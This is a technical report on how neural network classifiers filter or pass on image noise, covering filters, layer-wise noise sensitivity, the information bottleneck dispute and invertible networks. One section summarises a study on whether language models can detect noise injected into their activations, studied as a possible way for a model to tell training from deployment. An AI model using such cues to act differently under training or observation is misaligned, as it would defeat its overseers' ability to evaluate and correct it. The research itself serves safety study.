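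Borji and Lin (2020), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used noise to find out what units in a network respond to. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers show an animal random patterns and average the ones that made a nerve cell fire. Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns to small networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then averaged the patterns, weighting each by a unit's response. For first-layer units, the averages matched the filters' weights, including their oriented edges.

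The mathematics explains why. If a unit's response to a noise pattern N is w · N, then the average of response times pattern is σ²w, a copy of the filter. With a bias and a rectifier, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,w\cdot N+b)\,N\right] = \sigma^2\,p\,w,$$

where p is the probability that the unit responds at all. For the edge filter with a bias of −0.1, p is 0.0006, so the threshold makes the copy far fainter but doesn't change its shape. White noise contains a little of every pattern, and a first-layer unit responds to the share that resembles its own filter. In the CIFAR-10 network, some units came out "dead" with rectifiers, and the researchers replaced the rectifiers with a smoother function. Strong negative biases would produce such silence, but so would units that never respond to anything.

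Some of these faint resemblances affect the label the network assigns. Borji and Lin sorted pure noise images by the digit that the MNIST network assigned to them, then averaged each group. Most of the averages looked like the assigned digit. Matching test digits to these averages gave the right answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The test exaggerates how much such resemblances would matter in an ordinary noisy picture, because the noise images contained no real digit that could also influence the label.

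In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how AlexNet's first layer, which has 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, responds to noise. They ran clean photographs and copies with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08) through the network and measured how much each filter's responses varied from one position to the next. In the ordinary AlexNet, the responses varied more for the noisy copies, so the filters were letting noise through. In an adversarially trained AlexNet, the variation was almost the same with and without noise, although that network had never trained on Gaussian noise. Its filters were also visibly smoother.

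The first layer of an ordinary classifier can therefore leave a lot of noise in place. Adversarial training can make the filters smoother, but the adversarially trained AlexNet labelled 39.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.5% for the ordinary one. Smoother filters also do not guarantee better results on damaged pictures. Chen and colleagues took photographs that both versions of a network labelled correctly and applied all 15 kinds of damage from ImageNet-C. Adversarial training raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 35% to 45% but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58% to 39%, even though GoogLeNet's filters had also become smoother.

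Thresholding also appears in trained networks, sometimes without any averaging. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a network trained to withstand adversarial changes to handwritten digits. It used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, each with one nonzero weight. With the bias and the rectifier, each of these filters computes max(0, αx − β), where x is the value of one pixel and α and β are constants, so changing a dark pixel has no effect if it stays dark enough. Thresholding suits digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, much better than photographs, where shades of grey matter.

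Gavrikov and Keuper found a similar tendency when they compared 71 adversarially trained networks, all trained on CIFAR photographs, with ordinary networks of the same designs. In nearly all the adversarially trained networks, many first-layer filters just added up the colours of a single pixel, while the ordinary networks had the usual variety of filters. They suggest that these filters and the rectifier act together as a threshold, and show examples of activations in which the harmful change has disappeared from parts of the picture. But such filters don't form under every kind of adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports them on MNIST when the training limited the change to each pixel, but not when it limited the Euclidean length of the whole change.

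Single-pixel filters can also form when the training pictures have random gaps. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports them in a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with many pixels missing, and attributes them to the lost correlation between neighbouring pixels. This explanation is plausible, but averaging would also have helped to fill the gaps. Evidently, random damage to the input doesn't always lead to averaging in the first layer.

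### A network trained only to remove noise

If classifiers' early layers were mainly denoisers, we might expect them to resemble the early layers of a network trained only to denoise. Burger and colleagues examined such networks, mainly at a noise level of 25 on the 0-to-255 scale (σ ≈ 0.098), almost the same as in our running example. Their simplest network took patches of 17 by 17 pixels, passed them through one layer of 2,047 units, and returned a cleaned patch.

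Most of its filters were Gabor filters of various sizes and orientations, or dots covering only a few pixels. Classifiers have Gabor filters too, so finding them in a classifier's first layer isn't good evidence that the layer removes noise.

The weights of this denoiser were large, and when the researchers fed in pure noise and skipped the nonlinear step, leaving only the weighted sums, the output was noisier than the input. The output was less noisy with the nonlinear step, the function tanh, which squeezes every response into the range from −1 to 1. If a pattern drives a unit to 5, noise that moves it to 4 or 6 changes the result by less than 0.001. This effect, which Burger and colleagues call saturation, removes noise from strong responses. They contrast it with thresholding, which removes weak responses altogether. When they also set all responses below 1 to zero, the network still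 denoised, so the strong responses mattered most.

A rectifier has no upper limit, so it can't saturate. A classifier built with rectifiers can use the threshold to remove noise from weak responses, but it has no equivalent way to remove noise from strong ones within a single layer.

The denoisers' filters also depended on the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.04, they concentrated on the part of the patch that the network had to restore. At σ = 0.29, they drew on pixels farther away, as the Wiener formula predicts. However, the filters' appearance is a poor guide to how well a network denoises. Networks with two or four layers of units denoised better than the simple one, although many of their first-layer filters looked like noise.

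### First layers of vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes a set of weighted sums of the pixel values in each patch. This first layer, the patch embedding, is a convolution whose filters are the same size as the patches and don't overlap. In a version of CLIP with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each filter covers 588 values. A plain average over all of them would have a noise gain of 0.04, so filters this large can average away much of the noise. No rectifier directly follows the patch embedding, so there is no thresholding at this stage.

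The filters that form in practice vary with the training method. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) found more high-frequency patterns among the main patterns in the patch embeddings of DINOv2, a transformer that learns without labels, than in those of DeiT III, another transformer. This was judged by eye from pictures of the filters, without measurements.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the patch embedding of the standard CLIP with that of a copy given further adversarial training. The training strengthened the filters' response to low frequencies and weakened their response to high ones. When the researchers moved only the adversarially trained patch embedding into the standard CLIP, accuracy on a set of everyday objects rose from 0% to 55.0% under a strong adversarial attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Also moving the first attention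 module, which combines information from different patches, raised it to 80.7%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell as they replaced the early layers. The experiments didn't use random noise, so we can't calculate a noise gain from these results, but the standard CLIP's first layer evidently filters out much less high-frequency detail than it could.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, seem to find the opposite, but their result could come from averaging the activations over all the patches in a picture. They tested how well a linear formula could predict the amount of detail in 12 frequency bands from these averaged activations in CLIP and DINOv2. Just after the patch embedding, the correlation between prediction and truth was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the lowest band and only about half that for the next. Fine ripples fall in different positions in different patches, so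 they mostly cancel out in the average even if the layer passes them at full strength.

Predictions for every band improved in the middle layers. Those layers receive the picture only through the patch embedding, so the first layer probably passes on fine detail. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a formula might also predict the amount of fine detail from the subject, such as more for fur than for sky.

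### Details too small to average

The limit ‖s‖/σ on the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the pattern's size and contrast, so small or faint details stay noisy with any filter. The table below compares three patterns at σ = 0.1, each with a suitable filter. The filter for the line subtracts the average of the columns on either side, and the filter for the single pixel subtracts the average of its eight neighbours.

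| Pattern | Noise gain | Ratio at a contrast of 0.5 | Ratio at a contrast of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in a 7 by 7 patch | 0.31 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Line one pixel wide and seven long | 0.46 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Single pixel | 1.06 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

A filter with a noise gain above 1 amplifies noise. A threshold high enough to suppress the response to flat patches would also remove most faint lines and nearly all faint dots, along with much of the texture of fur.

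A classifier needs such filters. InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, contains units called high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. They help mark the outline of a furry animal against a blurred background. Earlier layers have to pass fine texture on to these units, along with any noise in the same frequencies. White noise also makes the smooth side look textured, so the contrast these units detect shrinks as σ rises.

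Later layers can recover some of the signal that a single small filter can't. A whisker 70 pixels long produces ten separate responses from filters seven pixels long. A unit that averages all ten has a signal-to-noise ratio about three times as high as that of any one response, or nearly 7 for a contrast of 0.1.

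## What happens to the noise in deeper layers

A unit deep in a network depends on a larger patch of the image than a first-layer filter does, so it can average more pixels. In VGG-19, where every filter covers 3 by 3 positions, a unit in the fourth layer depends on 14 by 14 pixels. Deeper layers could therefore remove much of the noise that the first layer lets through, but they could also amplify it. Experiments on VGG-19 have found both effects.

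### Noise injected at one layer

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, wanted to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still classify new pictures well. Part of their answer is that a trained network tolerates errors in its own activations. They took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with a length equal to 10% of the length of that input. They then tracked the relative error

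$$\frac{\lVert \hat x^{i}-x^i\rVert}{\lVert x^i\rVert}$$

through the layers above, where xⁱ is the list of values at layer i without the noise and x̂ⁱ is the same list with it. The relative error shrank rapidly from layer to layer.

Their explanation starts from the noise sensitivity of a mapping M at an input x:

$$\psi(M,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert M(x+\eta\lVert x\rVert)-M(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert M(x)\rVert^2}\right].$$

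Here η is white noise with a standard deviation of 1. If M only multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, the numerator is ‖x‖²‖Aη‖². Each row of A acts as one filter, and the noise in its response has a variance equal to the sum of its squared weights. Adding up the rows gives the sum of all the squared weights in the matrix, written ‖A‖²_F, so

$$\psi(A,x)=\frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert Ax\rVert^2}.$$

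The layer cushion μ is the largest number for which

$$\mu\,\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert x\rVert\le\lVert Ax\rVert$$

holds for every training picture, with x now standing for the rectified activations that the layer receives. The noise sensitivity is then at most 1/μ², so a larger cushion guarantees a lower sensitivity.

A layer with h inputs and cushion μ multiplies the relative error of white noise by at most about 1/(μ√h). A layer of random weights stretches all directions about equally, so its cushion is near 1/√h and it leaves the relative error roughly unchanged. With 512 inputs, 1/√h is 0.044. If training raised the cushion to 0.1, the layer would cut the relative error to 44% or less of its incoming value. The error would shrink because the noise spreads over all 512 directions, while the layer strongly amplifies only some of them, and the activations of real pictures point mostly along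 those.

Arora and colleagues found a much larger cushion in the trained VGG-19 than in one with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up. They also trained two AlexNets on CIFAR-10, one with real labels and one with shuffled labels. Both fitted their training labels perfectly, but the one trained on real labels had the larger cushion. These differences in cushion are a sign of learning, because the networks in each comparison had the same design. Tolerating random noise far better than adversarial changes is not such a sign, since even a linear classifier with random weights does so.

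The relative error can still be misleading. Suppose every picture produces activations of length 10, nearly all of which comes from a pattern common to all pictures, and changing the subject from a cat to a lorry moves the activations by only 1. Noise that moves them by 0.5 then gives a relative error of 5%, although it moves them half as far as changing the subject does.

### People and networks in two kinds of noise

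*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) compared 20 people with eight networks trained on ImageNet. The test used 800 greyscale photographs from 16 categories, such as "bear", "jeep" and "teapot". People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose a category. A network's answer was whichever of the 16 categories got the highest score.

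They mixed each photograph S with a noise image N in varying proportions:

$$T = wS+(1-w)N.$$

The weight w, called the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR), is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise, so lowering it both strengthens the noise and fades the photograph. Each pixel of the white noise had a standard deviation of one sixth of the black-to-white range. The running example of σ = 0.1 on a full-contrast photograph therefore has the same ratio of picture to noise as w ≈ 0.63.

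The other kind of noise was spatially correlated. The researchers gave it the average mix of spatial frequencies found in the 800 photographs but put the waves in random positions, which produces soft, cloud-like patterns. For each kind, they found the SSNR at which accuracy fell to 50%, so a lower threshold means more tolerance:

| | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
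| Networks trained on clean photographs | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks matched the people on clean pictures. In white noise, the people's threshold corresponds to σ ≈ 0.49 on a full-contrast photograph and the networks' to σ ≈ 0.14. Most of the networks lost accuracy steeply as the SSNR fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so the running example is close to the point where they begin to fail. Under heavy white noise, the networks kept returning a few answers, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch", whatever the picture showed.

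Which kind of noise is harder is more surprising than the size of the gap. Averaging over neighbouring pixels removes white noise but not correlated noise, so a system that averages well should do better with white noise. People did, but seven of the eight networks did worse with it. Jang and colleagues conclude that these networks fail to pool information over large enough areas.

This test was harder than adding independent noise to each colour. A greyscale picture presumably enters the network as three identical colour channels with identical noise, so averaging across colours would not reduce the noise. The networks, which ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-152, were also already old in 2021. The result still limits any claim that ordinary training produces good noise filtering.

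### What changes when the training pictures are noisy

The same researchers then trained VGG-19 further on noisy pictures. Training at a single noise level improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on clean ones. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures avoided this loss, and worked best when the noisy pictures had an SSNR of 0.2. At an SSNR of 0.1, the task became too hard to learn.

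A version of VGG-19 trained on clean pictures and on both white and correlated noise had lower thresholds than all 20 people and all eight original networks. It also performed better in white noise than in correlated noise, as people do. VGG-19's design therefore allowed it to average over large areas, but the original network lacked the right weights to do so.

To find out where in the network the improvement arose, the researchers compared each layer's activations for a clean picture with those for a noisy copy and recorded the SSNR at which the correlation between the two reached 0.5. In the ordinary VGG-19, this threshold rose by 0.008 per layer for white noise and 0.012 for correlated noise, so noise disturbed the higher layers more than the lower ones. After noise training, the threshold for white noise fell by 0.017 per layer. Over the 18 steps from the first layer to the last, the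 white-noise threshold rose by about 0.14 before noise training and fell by about 0.31 after it.

The two versions were almost equally sensitive in the first few layers and began to diverge at the fourth. Training hardly changed the first layer's weights but did change those of the second to seventeenth layers. A 3 by 3 filter covers too few pixels to average away much noise, which may explain why the benefit appears in deeper layers. But the researchers started with a network that already classified clean photographs and trained it at a low, fixed learning rate. A network trained on noisy pictures from the start might develop a different first layer.

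In another test, Jang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations for clean pictures and measured how much noise it could tolerate. In the ordinary network, classifiers trained on higher layers tolerated more noise, even though noise disturbed those layers' activations more. The higher layers separate the categories better, so their activations can change more before the classifier picks the wrong one.

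Noise training also made the network more like people in which photographs it found harder to recognize through noise. In a second experiment, 20 people watched each photograph emerge slowly from white noise and stopped it when they felt sure of the category, which gave a threshold for each photograph. Across the photographs, these thresholds correlated with the network's at 0.24 for ordinary VGG-19 and 0.53 for the noise-trained version. The thresholds of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so much of the variation in human thresholds remains unexplained.

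The researchers also recorded brain activity in eight people. A program identified the object less accurately from early visual areas' responses to pictures in white noise than from their responses to clean pictures. The researchers found no significant difference in the higher visual areas, which fits the idea that these areas pool over larger regions. However, accuracy there was lower overall, which makes a difference harder to detect.

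### Two results for VGG-19

Arora and colleagues found that noise shrinks as it passes through VGG-19, while Jang and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained VGG-19 becomes more sensitive to noise with depth. The results likely differ in part because the noise differed in strength. If the pixel values in a photograph typically differ from their mean by 0.25, 10% noise has a standard deviation of about 0.025. At an SSNR of 0.5, white noise is two thirds as strong as the picture.

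Weak noise switches few rectifiers on or off, so the network acts on the noise almost like a fixed matrix. Arora and colleagues assumed this in their proof and checked it for the small errors they studied. Strong noise switches many rectifiers and pushes some responses over thresholds that would have stopped weaker noise entirely, so the next layer receives false edges at full strength.

The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. Gaussian noise added at a middle layer spreads over all directions, including many that the next layer barely uses. Noise added to the photograph first passes through earlier filters, which keep whatever resembles their own patterns, so the part that reaches a middle layer may be more like the activations a real object produces.

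The experiments also differ in their data, number of labels and measure of disturbance, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. But together they rule out the idea that every layer of an ordinary classifier removes more of any noise in the photograph.

### Brightness and contrast in single units

Deeper layers can also lose information about real but unhelpful properties of a picture. In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues measured this in VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19. They sampled 250 units from each layer, showed the network 1,500 ImageNet photographs, and estimated the mutual information between each unit's response and simple properties of the image patch it depends on. They did the same for a network with random weights.

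Information about average brightness dropped sharply in the first layer of the trained network, where the filters had learned positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, like those of an edge filter. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer, and information about the direction of the main edge peaked in the fifth. Both then fell below their levels in the random network. Information about the object's identity emerged only in late layers.

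Muratore and colleagues call this distillation followed by pruning. They define contrast as the average strength of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which white noise would raise. Units insensitive to contrast may therefore be less sensitive to the presence of noise, but the researchers didn't add noise to test this.

A layer can retain a property that is hard to read from any single unit. Suppose one unit's response is a strong stripe pattern plus the brightness, and another's is the same stripe pattern minus the brightness. Either response alone is a poor guide to brightness, because the stripes vary much more than the brightness does. Subtracting the second response from the first gives exactly twice the brightness. Muratore and colleagues point out that their single-unit measure can rise as well as fall with depth, since the data processing inequality applies only to whole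 layers. Their result is therefore not evidence that deeper layers erase information.

### Why erasure is hard to measure

The natural measure of erasure is I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer's activations T. But in an ordinary network it hardly changes during training, because the network adds no randomness.

Suppose we draw one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs at random. Its identity has an entropy of log₂ 1,280,000 ≈ 20.3 bits. If no two photographs produce exactly the same activations in a given layer, the activations determine which one we drew, so the mutual information I(X;T) between the photograph and its activations is 20.3 bits. This is true both before and after training, however slightly the activations differ.

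If the inputs can take any value on a continuous scale, I(X;T) is typically infinite. Even when an activation is only 0.001x, every further decimal place of it gives another decimal place of x, without limit. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2018) describes the quantity as "provably vacuous" in such networks. There can be exceptions when a rectifier sends several inputs to zero, and a real computer stores only a limited number of digits, but neither makes I(X;T) a useful measure of how strongly noise affects a layer.

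### The dispute over compression

A year earlier, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, had reported that I(X;T) does fall during training. They plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, the two quantities in the information bottleneck formula. Both rose during a short first phase. During a much longer second phase, information about the input slowly fell, which they attributed to random drift in the weights once the error had become small. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also claimed that this compression is what makes networks work on new data.

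If that were true in general, networks would normally discard noise during training. But researchers could get finite, changing values only by measuring the activations coarsely, typically by sorting them into bins.

Binning can make a unit appear to lose information about its input. Let x be a random number between −1 and 1, and suppose a unit computes tanh(wx) and we sort its output into 20 bins of width 0.1. With w = 1, the outputs spread over 16 bins, and the binned output carries 4.0 bits of information about x. With w = 50, nearly all the outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the binned output carries 1.3 bits. The exact output still determines x in both cases. Weights often grow during training, so a network of tanh units can appear to compress its input simply because more of them saturate.

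Andrew Saxe and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), they attributed the falling curve to saturation and didn't find the same shape with rectifiers, which have no upper limit. But the 2022 paper reports that a network of rectifiers trained on MNIST digits did show both phases under a different method of estimation. So whether compression appears depends on the network and on how compression is measured.

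Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the network. They added a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit and made it part of the network's operation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, where the noise or the bins existed only in the measurement. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) writes a layer of such a network as T = S + Z, where S is a fixed function of the previous layer and Z is the added noise. For the first hidden layer, where X fixes S,

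$$I(X;T)=h(S+Z)-h(Z),$$

with h standing for the version of entropy that applies to continuous variables. This quantity is finite and depends on how far apart the activations are compared with Z.

The difference is large for faint traces. Take the running example, and suppose that a layer passes on each of the 150,528 noise values at one thousandth of its strength, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Without internal noise, nothing is lost. If each unit also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the information that survives is

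$$150{,}528\times\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+0.01^2\right)\approx 11\text{ bits}$$

out of about a million. Weak activations amount to erasure only if something in the network is noisy enough to cover them.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that I(X;T) can fall during training in these noisy networks because the activations of pictures with the same label move closer together, which is called clustering. Networks without internal noise also clustered their inputs, and binning had been a rough way of detecting this. Goldfeld and colleagues also presented evidence that compression may not be what makes a network work on new data. Clustering is close to what this report calls activation invariance, so the dispute arose largely because two different properties had the same name.

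Later estimates haven't restored the original claim. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) tracked the layers of a noisy network with ten labels through training. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss, but there was no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases varied between layers. Information is very hard to estimate in high dimensions, so the method first reduces each picture, and each layer's output, to four numbers. Four numbers can capture almost none of the white noise, so this method can't show whether a layer erases it.

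### A network that can run backwards

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) built *i-RevNet*, a convolutional network whose input can be computed exactly from its last convolutional layer, so that layer still contains all the information about any noise added to the input.

Each block splits its values into two halves, a and b, and returns

$$(a,\,b)\;\longrightarrow\;(b,\;a+F(b)),$$

where F is a small convolutional network with rectifiers. F itself can lose information. If a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block returns 5 and 28. To go back, we apply F to the 5, get 25, and subtract it from 28 to recover 3. Ordinary networks also merge neighbouring responses to shrink the picture. According to *PIE* (2021), which develops a related design, i-RevNet avoids this loss with a downsampling step of its own, at the price of never reducing the number of values.

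On ImageNet, i-RevNet was as accurate as ordinary residual networks with a similar number of layers. When its input is a noisy photograph, its last convolutional layer still contains the million bits of noise. Anyone who also has the clean photograph can recover the noise exactly by reconstructing the input from that layer and subtracting the clean version. A network can therefore classify photographs well without discarding any information about the input before its final step.

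That final step has to erase nearly all the noise, because it turns the last layer into 1,000 scores. At 32 bits each, these hold at most 32,000 bits, about 3% of what is needed to record the noise. Layer size also forces ordinary networks to erase most of the noise, but only near the end. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, or 3.2 million bits, which is enough to record all the noise. The network then averages over the 49 positions, leaving 2,048 numbers that hold at most 65,536 bits. Before that average, ResNet-50's rectifiers and pooling may erase the noise, but the size of its layers doesn't force it to.

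The design of i-RevNet also limits how it can suppress noise. When the network adds F(b) to a, it shears the space of activations without changing volumes, like sliding the cards in a deck. For small noise, the network acts like a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Because volume is preserved, the stretch factors multiply to 1, so the average of their squares is at least 1. White noise is spread equally over all directions, so its typical length can't fall below σ√d at any depth. Noise can therefore become less important in such a network only if differences between subjects grow.

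Jacobsen and colleagues report that the classes progressively separate and contract with depth. This can happen while the volume stays constant, because photographs differ mainly in a small share of the directions, and the network can shrink some of these while stretching others. However, they compared accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that i-RevNet tolerates white noise as well as an ordinary network does.

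### Noise that a language model can report

An experiment on language models shows that a network can also use a trace of noise while still doing its normal task. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, reported tests of four models with 8 to 32 billion weights in April 2026. The team, mostly from the AI safety organisation LawZero, wanted to know whether such disturbances might let a model tell training from normal use.

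The researchers left the input text clean and added Gaussian noise to the models' activations at every layer for one sentence. In other trials they applied dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. They then asked a multiple-choice question about what had happened.

When asked which of two sentences in the prompt had been disturbed, all four models reached an accuracy of about 80% or more at some noise strength, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. To check whether the noise simply drew the models' answers towards the noisy sentence, the researchers also asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly. The range was wide for some models but tiny for the Llama model, from σ = 0.01 to 0.011 on the scale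 of its activations.

Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of doing so without examples, and it strongly preferred the answer "dropout". At the strongest settings, it chose "dropout" in 99.2% of the dropout trials and "noise" in 15.5% of the noise trials, an average accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it chose "jitter" in 89.6% of the noise trials. Meaningless labels such as X and Y produced no such pattern. With nine labelled examples of each kind in the prompt, its average accuracy rose above 70%.

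There is strong evidence that models can detect and locate the noise, but the evidence that they can identify it as noise comes mainly from one model. The experiment shows that a model can answer correctly without having erased the noise. It doesn't show that noise in a photograph would leave a usable trace, because noise added at every layer reaches the top without passing through many layers that might remove it.

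### The Telephone Theorem

Two general accounts describe how detail gets lost when information passes through many stages. The researcher John Wentworth set out the simpler one in a 2021 blog post, *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n stages, each computed only from the one before. By the data processing inequality,

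$$I(M_0;M_1)\ge I(M_0;M_2)\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

A sequence that never rises and can't go below zero must approach a limit. Near that limit, each stage loses almost no information, so whatever survives in the long run must pass through later stages almost intact.

Wentworth then asks what perfect transmission requires. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, they must give the same probabilities for it:

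$$P(M_0\mid M_n)=P(M_0\mid M_{n+1}).$$

The list of probabilities computed from one stage therefore always equals the list computed from the next. Wentworth calls this kind of equality between quantities computed from successive stages a deterministic constraint. In a closed box of gas, the energy and the number of molecules likewise stay the same from one moment to the next, while the positions of individual molecules soon become unpredictable.

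Averaging can preserve information even as noise accumulates. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation s in every cut. No single string preserves the original length, but the average length at stage n differs from the average at the previous stage by an error with variance s²/2ⁿ, and these variances add up to only s². The average therefore stays within about s of the original length however many stages there are, for the same reason that many noisy pixels can reveal an edge.

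The theorem is true but weaker than its name suggests. A reader commented on the post that the mathematics is nearly tautological, since it amounts to saying that the probabilities are enough for prediction and that information can't keep falling forever. The reader also noted that the proof covers the case where information stops changing completely at some stage, and that slow convergence still needs a precise statement.

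Depth also limits how well the theorem applies to classifiers. If each of 50 layers lost 10% of the remaining information about some detail, about 0.5% would be left at the end, which is close to the theorem's all-or-nothing picture. With a 1% loss per layer, about 60% would be left.

The invertible network, i-RevNet, satisfies the theorem without losing anything. Every layer up to the last convolutional one contains enough information to reconstruct the whole photograph, including its noise. The theorem doesn't imply that a network will lose any details, or specify which ones. It is more informative about networks with internal noise, such as those that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, where a detail survives many layers only if the network protects it, for instance by storing many copies.

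### Renormalisation and bounds on discarded detail

The second account borrows from renormalisation, a family of methods in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. Each step averages out the finest details, then rescales what remains so that the description still predicts large-scale measurements correctly. Physicists call a quantity relevant if its effect grows over these steps and irrelevant if its effect shrinks.

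White noise in a photograph is irrelevant in this sense. Replacing each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average halves the standard deviation of the noise. Five such steps reduce a picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 and the noise from σ = 0.1 to about 0.003, while a shape that fills a quarter of the frame keeps its brightness. ResNet-50 also goes from 224 positions per side to 7, but it uses learned filters instead of plain averages, so it may not shrink the noise by the same factor.

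In a 2021 conference talk, *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues connected this idea to the information bottleneck. They showed that, for physical systems described by a field theory, the details worth keeping under the bottleneck formula are the ones physicists already consider most relevant, and they confirmed this numerically. Photographs and trained classifiers are not known to meet the conditions of that result.

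In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation to analyse neural networks. They distinguish the coarse-graining that a network may carry out itself from the coarse-graining that a researcher imposes to understand it. They mainly want a guarantee that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the details it leaves out cannot alter a chosen measurement by more than a stated amount ε. They call this property separation of scales.

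The paper is a research agenda and proves no such bound. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with a toy model that has a known hierarchy of details and a general tool for extracting such hierarchies from real networks. They expect rigorous bounds at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions, and think a probabilistic version is more achievable than a strict one. They note that the approach could fail if the researcher chooses the wrong notion of scale, or if a detail is "dangerously irrelevant", meaning it shrinks at every step but still has a decisive effect on the final measurement.

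A strict bound has to cover adversarial perturbations as well as random noise, so evidence that a classifier tolerates noise on average can't provide one. Suppose a photograph lies 0.1 from a flat boundary, and someone adds white noise at σ = 0.1 in a random 1% of the directions. The noise would hardly ever carry the photograph across the boundary, but they would be wrong to conclude that those directions are irrelevant. By the √d law, a well-chosen change of length about 1 within them reaches the boundary.

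The invertible network i-RevNet rules out one reading of the renormalisation picture, in which each layer permanently averages details away. Separation of scales could still hold in this network, because it limits how much the details affect a measurement and doesn't require them to disappear. That limit applies only to the measurement the researcher chose. If the measurement is the score for "cat", the grain in the photograph might have almost no effect. But a program that read the same last layer to identify the camera would have as much information about the sensor's fingerprint as one that received the photograph itself.

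## Why training produces noise filtering that nobody asked for

Ordinary training can add to the noise tolerance a classifier has without training, even though the loss has no term that rewards a layer for removing noise. This happens because noise that reaches the class scores sometimes makes the correct label less probable, which raises the loss.

Filtering that arises this way is instrumental, meaning that training produces it because it lowers the loss, although the loss has no term for it. The term does not imply intention. If filtering is instrumental, a network will filter out noise only as far as the noise reduces accuracy on the training pictures, and will use the noise if it helps to predict the label.

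### One training step on a noisy pattern

A toy problem shows the effect after a single training step. Every picture is x = yμ + N, where the label y is +1 or −1, μ is a fixed pattern and N is white noise. The input dimension d is 10,000, the noise level σ is 1 (on an arbitrary scale, not the black-to-white one) and the length of μ is 4. The pattern's typical size is therefore about 0.04 per value, so the noise is 25 times as strong.

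The classifier is linear, returns the sign of w · x, and starts with all its weights at zero. Its loss on one picture is ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)), and the gradient at w = 0 is −½yx. One step of gradient descent on n pictures, with learning rate η, therefore gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \frac{\eta}{2n}\left(n\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i N_i\right).$$

The n copies of μ all point the same way, so their sum has length n‖μ‖. The noise patterns point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their sum has length only about σ√(nd). The signal part of the weights therefore grows as n, while the noise part grows only as √n.

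On a new picture, the pattern contributes w · μ to the score and the noise has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2 d/n}}.$$

| Training pictures | Signal-to-noise ratio | New pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 625 | 2.8 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 99.995% |
| No limit | 4 | 99.997% |

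With one training picture, the weights are almost entirely a copy of that picture's noise. With 625, the noise part of the weights and the part along μ are equally long. With more pictures, the weights approach a multiple of μ, which is the matched filter for that pattern, the filter an engineer would design to reject the noise. The training step produces nearly this filter even though it only makes the correct labels more probable.

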